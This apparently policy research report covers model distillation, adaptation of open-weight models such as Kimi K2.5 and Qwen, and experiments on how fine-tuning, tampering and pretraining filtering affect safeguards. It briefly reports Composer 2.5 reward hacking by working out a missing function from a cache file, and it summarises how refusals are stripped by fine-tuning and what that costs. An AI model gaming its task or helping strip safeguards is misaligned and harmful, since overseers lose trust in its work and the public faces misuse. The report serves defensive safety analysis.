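Comparing Moonshot with Z.AI will be a better test of whether scarcity drives distillation once the chip rule takes full effect in February 2027. Moonshot trains its models on rented foreign compute, while Z.AI has its own data centre, now partly running, with Chinese chips. If scarcity drives distillation, Moonshot's use of it should grow faster than Z.AI's. The comparison will require better data than American companies' occasional reports of the accounts they have caught.

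### Controlling access to the teacher

American companies cannot control what a Chinese developer does with their models' answers, so they try to stop the developer from getting useful ones. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

**Identity checks.** Anthropic can require customers to prove who they are if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, and it bans those who fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest customers, but the others have to hand over personal documents, and some may not have any that Anthropic accepts. A reseller with a stolen identity or a real customer's login details may still pass.

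**Detection.** Automated systems look for large numbers of repetitive requests that come from coordinated accounts and concentrate on a few valuable skills. Honest customers can look similar, for example when a company tests a new product on thousands of nearly identical questions. When distillers are rare, even a very accurate detector flags many honest accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them belonging to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 21,600 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts will be innocent. Detection also requires the AI company to examine customers' traffic, which is a problem for customers who want it to keep no records.

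**Sharing signals.** Distillers spread their requests over several companies and cloud services, so each company sees only part of a campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI want AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access to compare what they see. This is probably the best answer to distillers who switch from one teacher model to another. But an honest customer whom one company wrongly flags may then lose access to several.

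**Altered outputs.** The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. They want companies to do this without telling the user (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). This is the most worrying of the four measures for honest users. A customer whose account is closed knows it and can appeal, but the 10,000 innocent customers in the example above would get worse answers and have no reason to suspect it. If they were writing software or looking up medical information, they might act on the errors.

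Milder changes affect everyone a little. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training but also gives honest developers less information for working out why the model made a mistake. Anthropic has also limited how far new API customers can edit the earlier part of a conversation. Such restrictions can also hinder legitimate research. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the White House calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

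The defences work to some extent. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Z.AI's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A distiller needs only one good teacher model, so a company that strengthens its defences may mostly divert distillers to its competitors.

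### Answers already collected

None of these controls affects answers that a developer already has. A transcript is a text file, so its owner can copy it, sell it and train on it repeatedly without querying the teacher again, even if the account that produced it has been closed. Anthropic reports that some resellers of access to Claude record their customers' conversations and sell them, and that SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought this way. These customers may have been ordinary users who didn't know their conversations would be used for distillation.

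Collected answers lose value as better teachers appear. Claude's advantage in agent-like tasks made it an attractive teacher in February, and Lambert expected that advantage to become less distinctive within months. But by then a developer may have trained a model on the answers and published its weights. The agencies say that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If some of what Kimi K2 learned carried over into Kimi K2.5, Thinking Machines may have learned from OpenAI's model indirectly, with Moonshot's permission and without sending OpenAI any requests.

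Just Security concludes that technical defences will never be enough and that the government should punish the companies responsible. It recommends first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which would require a licence for exporting American technology to them, and then imposing blocking sanctions if they continue. The threat of losing chips might deter a company that still depends on them. But the Commerce Department put Z.AI on the list in January 2025, about a year and a half before the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the company.

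## Companies that build on open-weight models

If Chinese developers adapt existing models because of chip controls, developers outside China should have less reason to do so. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding program, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi are two well-documented cases of developers outside China adapting Chinese open-weight models. Neither is a perfect example of a developer with unrestricted access to compute. Cursor faced no export controls but says it was short of compute, and the United States has required licences for advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates since 2023.

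### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor released Composer 2, a model for programming, in March 2026. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies its base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The other two candidates, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-5, were also Chinese. Cursor tested the candidates' knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's own private code, but it did not test their safety. DeepSeek's model did best on two of these tests, but Cursor chose Kimi for its general performance and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

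Cursor then continued pre-training Kimi on mostly code data, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where it could edit files and run commands. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
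| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and closely resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 barely beats the score Moonshot reports for Kimi.

This adaptation took a lot of compute. Dataconomy quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same base and released in May, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85%. Cursor therefore used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5. If Moonshot trained Kimi on at least 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the amounts are:

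- Kimi K2.5: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Cursor's training for Composer 2: 3 × 2.9 × 10^24 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- Cursor's training for Composer 2.5: 5.7 × 2.9 × 10^24 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The training for Composer 2 would take about 11 months on 758 H100s, the most that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without a licence.

These may be overestimates. Cursor doesn't say whether it measured compute in FLOP, chip hours or money, and, as with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning makes up a much larger share of chip hours than of FLOP. Robinson also gave the figure while critics were accusing Cursor of hiding its use of Kimi, so the company had good reason to make the base model sound unimportant.

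Cursor's reinforcement learning also shows that inference chips in scattered places can contribute to training. Cursor's partner Fireworks AI generated the model's attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each update, every cluster downloaded only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes. None of them needed a direct connection to the training cluster. A limit that covers only the chips at one site would miss much of this work.

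Cursor had commercial reasons to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while reselling their models, so its costs depend on its rivals. Cursor priced Composer 2 at a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from an open model also let it give customers something useful quickly, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April, it said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and had wanted to train on a much larger scale.

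Cursor published little about misuse. The behavioural tests in its technical report check, for example, whether the model follows instructions and leaves code alone when a user only asks a question, but not whether it refuses to write malware. In its benchmark comparison, Cursor counted safeguards against GPT-5.4 by scoring five Terminal-Bench tasks as failures because OpenAI's filters blocked them.

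In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor disclosed reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model once worked out a missing function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught such cases with monitoring tools. Customers can use Composer only through Cursor's products, so the company can filter requests and close accounts, which Moonshot cannot do to people who download Kimi.

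### K2 Think

MBZUAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, launched K2 Think in September 2025. As Cheng, Fan and colleagues explain in *K2-Think* (2025), they started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which DeepSeek had also used for one of R1's students. They improved it in three stages:

| Stage | Method | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on another model's written reasoning | About 79% |
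| Reinforcement learning | About 92,000 problems with checkable answers | 86% |
| Extra inference | Another model writes a plan, K2 Think makes three attempts, and a separate model picks the best | 91% |

DeepSeek's student scored 72.6% on the same exam. Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly on the Qwen base. This improved the base by nearly 40%, compared with 5% for the fine-tuned model, but the result was still well behind. This supports DeepSeek's finding that learning from a stronger model's answers works better than direct reinforcement learning at this size.

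The added training was probably tiny compared with Qwen's pre-training. Suppose that the fine-tuning data had two million examples of 10,000 tokens each, that the training went through them one and a half times, and that reinforcement learning used 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens for each problem:

- Fine-tuning: 6 × 32 billion × 3 × 10^10 tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP
- Reinforcement learning: 8 × 32 billion × 2.9 × 10^10 tokens ≈ 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP

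Together, that is about 0.4% of the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used to pre-train the base. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the share is only 4%. Cursor, by contrast, reports using several times its base model's compute. "Adapting an open-weight model" can therefore mean anything from a few days' work to a project larger than the original training run. This difference also matters for when a company that adapts a model acquires legal duties of its own.

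Cheng and colleagues chose Qwen to test training methods that they could later apply to the institute's own base models. The 32-billion-parameter model was small enough for quick experiments and could run on modest hardware. Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would come from the researchers' methods. They don't give a shortage of compute as a reason for the choice. In January 2026 the institute replaced Qwen with its own 70-billion-parameter base, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* calls the result "fully sovereign".

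MBZUAI published much more about safety than Cursor did. Cheng and colleagues ran 100 prompts from each of a series of public safety tests and scored the share of safe responses:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeping to safe behaviour over a long conversation | 0.89 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.83 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | 0.72 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 |

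K2 Think scored poorly on some of the tests behind these averages. On a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, it responded safely only 47% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the sample was small. MBZUAI still released the weights, and the terms of use on the *K2-Think* page of IFM, the MBZUAI institute that made the model, forbid illegal uses and make users solely responsible for the consequences. The safety results include no scores for Qwen, so they don't show whether the adaptation made the model more or less safe. Since K2 Think started from a base model without instruction training, it probably learned most of its refusals from the fine-tuning data.

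### How many derivatives there are

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. This figure includes both original models and derivatives, but few organisations can afford to pre-train a model. Even if a thousand organisations had each published ten original models, those would make up only 5% of the total. Nearly all the rest must be derivatives or copies, such as versions compressed to run on smaller computers.

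The total is a poor measure of how much people use derivatives. Most models attract few users. K2 Think had an international launch, but its Hugging Face page showed only 209 downloads in a month. The total also leaves out derivatives whose developers keep the weights private, such as Cursor's Composer 2, although The Decoder reports that Cursor has more than a million daily users.

Developers can publish a derivative of an open-weight model without any safety results. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for testing open-weight models before release, and found that practices differed greatly even among large companies. In 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home has less money for testing than a large company does, and less reputation to lose.

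### How a derivative's origin gets lost

When Cursor announced Composer 2, it didn't mention Kimi. In October 2025, as Willison noted, one of its researchers had also avoided a direct question about whether the first Composer was a fine-tuned open model. The Decoder reports that Composer 2's use of Kimi came out only after Moonshot's employees investigated. A Cursor co-founder then called the omission "a miss". Moonshot didn't object to the use itself, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

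MBZUAI disclosed its use of Qwen in K2 Think's technical report, but its launch statement (MBZUAI, 2025) does not mention Qwen and calls the model "fully open source", from the training data onwards. Four months later, MBZUAI described the model's second version as the first to be open from the pre-training data onwards.

Renaming a model is the simplest way to obscure its origin. Further training also changes the weights, so the derivative's file no longer matches the original. Light fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so someone who has both files can still compare them to see whether the models are related. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders have to infer the origin from the model's behaviour and from accidental clues.

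Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student and teacher models don't have to share any weights. K2 Think started with Qwen's weights but learned its style of reasoning from answers generated by another model, AM-Thinking-v1. Composer may indirectly derive from OpenAI's GPT-4o, if American agencies are right that Moonshot used that model to train Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5.

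If a tester discovers a dangerous weakness in Kimi, companies that use Composer won't know to check for it unless Cursor has told them that Composer is built on Kimi. Even then, someone still has to test Composer itself, because its extensive further training may have removed the weakness or introduced a new one.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that they save money. Cursor's customers got a competitive model for programming at a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor didn't have to pay for pre-training. Özcan and colleagues also expect wider economic benefits, but they infer these mostly from studies of open-source software and open science because there is little direct evidence about AI models.

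Another argument is local control. Alibaba can't withdraw a copy of Qwen that someone has downloaded, raise its price or read the questions users ask it. The Week's *Efficiency over scale* (2026) quotes MBZUAI as defining sovereignty more strictly, as "owning the full lifecycle of the model without hidden dependencies". By that standard, building on someone else's weights gives only partial control, so MBZUAI pre-trained its own base model.

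Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, presented K2 Think as a step towards "reproducible and accountable AI". Anyone can rerun its safety tests or try harder ones. Outsiders lose this benefit when a company makes a private derivative, as Cursor did.

Safety researchers need a model's weights for experiments that an API rarely permits. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal calculations, test how easily they can remove its safeguards, and try ways to make removal harder. Researchers outside the large laboratories would struggle to do much of this work without open-weight models.

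The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, and licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. They would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with tighter restrictions on more dangerous models.

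Such restrictions would affect some of the benefits more than others. Cursor worked with Kimi on Fireworks's platform, so a similar arrangement could have given it a cheap base model even if Moonshot hadn't published the weights. Vetted researchers could get access on similar terms. But local control requires a copy that the original developer can't take back.

### How much a compute limit explains

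Cursor's compute has since increased greatly, which makes the company a good test of whether scarcity causes adaptation. Its April partnership gave it access to SpaceX's data centres, including Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of a million H100s. That is about 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in August. By May, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. In July the two released Grok 4.5, which Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes as jointly trained, with new safeguards to match its hacking abilities. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which named access to more chips as the main benefit. By the end of November, Cursor's product had become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

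Once Cursor had enough compute, it began pre-training, as the scarcity explanation predicts. But Robinson had said in March, before the partnership, that Cursor would eventually do its own pre-training, and its new owner already developed models. Cursor also kept selling Composer 2.5 and plans more models of that size. It may still be learning from other companies' models, too, because Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's users and their coding agents. Those tokens may contain answers from the Anthropic and OpenAI models that Cursor also offered.

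Cursor was short of compute for commercial reasons, not because of a law or embargo. Most developers are in the same position because they could never afford to pre-train a leading model. They already adapt open-weight models and would continue to do so under a legal limit on training compute. A limit would mainly change the behaviour of the few companies that can pre-train at the largest scale. If it counted all the compute that went into a model, it would also restrict adaptation on Cursor's scale. It would hardly affect work like K2 Think's, which would add very little to the total.

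## Experiments on removing and preserving safeguards

MBZUAI published no baseline for K2 Think's safety scores, but other researchers have measured how distillation and fine-tuning affect safeguards. In their experiments, some distilled models never learned to refuse dangerous requests, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals that models already had, and deliberate tampering removed them. A developer who loses safeguards by accident can often restore them easily. Deliberate removal is much harder to prevent, and the most promising defence, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, is available only to whoever pre-trains it.

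### Students that never learn to refuse

DeepSeek's six small R1 students are a good test case because anyone can download them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six for the telecoms company China Unicom. They used multiple-choice questions to see how well each model recognised risky content, and open questions to see how often it gave harmful answers. They also tested an instruction-tuned version of each underlying Qwen or Llama model. The figures are percentages:

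| Model | Risky content recognised, instruction-tuned | Risky content recognised, R1 student | Harmful answers, instruction-tuned | Harmful answers, R1 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

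Four of the six students were worse at recognising risky content, but four gave fewer harmful answers. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students did worse on both measures.

Five of the students did not start from the models they are compared with, although Zhang and colleagues treat these as comparisons before and after distillation. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists plain pre-trained models as the starting points for those five, and an instruction-tuned model only for Llama 70B. The five had therefore never had the safety training that the comparison models received, and had to learn refusals mainly from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, most of which predated R1's training in harmlessness.

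Choosing safer examples only partly solves the problem. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), student models still gave harmful answers after training on safe answers from R1. The researchers traced this to R1's reasoning before those answers, in which it sometimes wavered about whether to help or mentioned harmful details. Filtering out all such patterns reduced the success rate of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter student from 45% to 21%.

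*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a similar failure with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but its students became less safe than they were before distillation. Distillation may have magnified the teacher's small flaws or undone some of the students' earlier safety training.

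These experiments broadly support Anthropic's prediction that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments used the answers that Chinese developers allegedly took from Claude, and those developers may have added their own safety training.

Adding safeguards takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and the models distilled from it on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety with reasoning, a sixteenth as many as DeepSeek had used for distillation. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points, harmful answers fell by about 1.5 points, and the models reasoned about as well as before. A company with enough compute to distil a model therefore also has enough to teach it to refuse.

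### Harmless training that erodes refusals

The 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from a model that already had safety training, so it can show erosion. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared it with that original model on four sets of harmful requests, with OpenAI's o3-mini as a reference. The figures are percentages of safe responses:

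| Type of request | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 student | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 70.1 |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 80.9 |
| Running harmful code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student did worse than the original Llama on all four, although Llama was not very safe either. But the same student gave harmful answers half as often as Llama on China Unicom's questions. The two teams tested different kinds of requests in different languages, and a developer who ran only one team's tests could miss the damage.

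Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces the finding to Qi and colleagues and cites later work showing that the choice of harmless examples matters.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether distillation has the same effect. They took three small models with safety training and distilled each from a larger model of the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. In one version the training text included the special markers that chatbots use to separate a user's turn from the model's. In the other it was plain text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered on the test where its safety fell most:

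| Student | Test | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The changes were much smaller on other tests. On one, the Llama student answered 5% of harmful requests, up from 3%. The chat format also made the students better at following ordinary instructions, so a developer who measured only usefulness would choose the less safe version.

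Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format of the student's training text, but their figures suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters more. When only the teacher or only the student used the chat format, the Gemma student answered fewer than 19% of the requests on SORRY-Bench.

Erosion of this kind may leave much of the original safety training in place. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after its refusals have weakened. The model would then still distinguish harmful requests but refuse them less often, which could help explain why a little extra training restores refusals. But Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation in the chat format also blurred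 this internal distinction.

### Deliberate removal

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 attempts for each pairing of model and method. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. The 21 models included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks or tampering.

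Hossain and colleagues also note that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights, but that the best defences have lasted several hundred steps in independent tests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the compute needed for that much fine-tuning as negligible.

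Most people who want an unrestricted model do not have to remove the safeguards themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more burdensome.

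### Lost refusals and added ability

A model can give dangerous help only if it answers the request and is capable of answering it well. Removing refusals makes it answer more requests, but doesn't make it more capable. Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous requests, its answers average 60 points out of 100 for quality, and refusals score 0. Its average score is 3. If tampering makes it answer every request at the same quality, the score rises to 60, although the model is no more capable than before. If the tampering also damages the model, so that its answers average only 10 points, the score is 10 even though the model never refuses.

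Hossain and colleagues limited how much general ability a model could lose because, without the limit, some attacks produced models that looked very harmful but had lost much of the competence needed to make their answers useful.

Distillation can make a model refuse less and make its unsafe answers more useful to the person asking, as it did with the Llama student that Zhou and colleagues tested. In simulated phishing conversations, a grading model rated the student's persuasive skill at an average of 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for the original.

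A model can become more capable of causing harm even when every training example is harmless. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. A company may therefore help make someone else's model more dangerous even if it blocks every dangerous answer from its own.

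### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute but could not build such a model from scratch. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, enough to run 758 H100s (roughly the threshold in the November chip rule) for about four weeks.

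The researchers trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Refusals were easy to remove, falling to nearly 0% on unsafe requests, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

The study compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other open-weight models did not get the extra training that gpt-oss did, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available.

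**Biology.** On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused. The tampered version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

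Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using a web browser. Extra inference helped little, and on two of the tests, taking the most common of several answers did not raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues had found a similar limit in medicine.

**Hacking.** The original model never refused these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

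OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results informed the company's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability even with OpenAI's best training methods. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

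The study is a much better test than counting refusals in the released version, but it may still have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple software tools. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because successive releases could each look acceptable beside the last but together reach a dangerous level. The result applies to one model from 2025, and the researchers expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. It therefore offers little reassurance about stronger open-weight models released since.

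OpenAI had also tried to reduce gpt-oss's biological knowledge during pre-training by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little.

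### Filtering dangerous material out of pre-training

A more thorough filter gave a very different result. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pre-trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from all the text, and others from text that the researchers had filtered for dangerous biology in up to two stages:

1. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
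2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main pre-training set. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute for training the model. Training took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the classifier used about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge but are not very dangerous themselves. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it throughout, lasting more than ten times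 as long as models whose defences were added after pre-training.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a leading defence that developers add after pre-training to disrupt a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

Resistance to 10,000 training steps is still only a modest computing barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or perhaps $100 of rented chip time. It used roughly 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a tenth of what the filter's classifier had used. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than compute. The harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous ones might need rarer expertise. A limit on training compute would therefore do almost nothing to stop such an attack, but the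 shortage of expert data might stop it.

The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still use text on a subject missing from their training data. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The filter therefore offers less protection when the model is an agent that can search the web. The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without a model. That is a good answer when one document contains everything, but a weaker one when the user needs the model to combine many technical sources.

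Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simple tendencies, such as producing abusive text, or knowledge of niche scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This gap is important because some of the clearest gains from extra inference have been in hacking.

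### Later tests of filtering

Follow-up experiments have mostly used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was only about 1/30. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after pre-training. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it.

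Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), however, cites evidence that a roughly constant number of bad examples can influence a model of any size, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. It proposes instead to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of the model during training and then delete that part. In one test, 144 million tokens of unwanted text went unlabelled, but the model learned only about as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The experiments on how this method scales used models of at most 64 million parameters. Rathi and Radford's direct measurements are better evidence about filtering, but their models were also far smaller than those Cursor and MBZUAI adapted.

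In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. To make the resulting billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as when filtering was used alone.

The evidence is weaker for specialised biology models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, filtered many viral sequences out of the training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover the missing abilities through fine-tuning.

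Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) challenged the original result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by retesting two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They measured how well each learned to answer questions on dangerous biology in 293 steps of fine-tuning. Without further changes, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. After a preparatory change that took little compute and left its original answers the same, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

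Rosati and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. They ran each test only three times, with far fewer steps than the original 10,000. The altered filtered model still scored 54% on questions outside the training set, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one, though a gap of that size could be chance. The experiment does show that a defence can look strong against one attack and weak against another. The number of steps a model withstands in one attack is therefore a poor guarantee that it will resist others, even if filtering did keep the knowledge out.

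The contrast with gpt-oss may exist because OpenAI filtered less strictly. It reduced some biology datasets by about half, while the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed every document with two suspicious terms. A large model can probably learn a lot of biology from the remaining half. This explanation is hard to confirm because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how they checked the result.

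### The stage an adapter skips

Fine-tuning an adapter to add refusals to a model takes little compute, but other people can remove the refusals with just as little. More durable protection requires control over pre-training.

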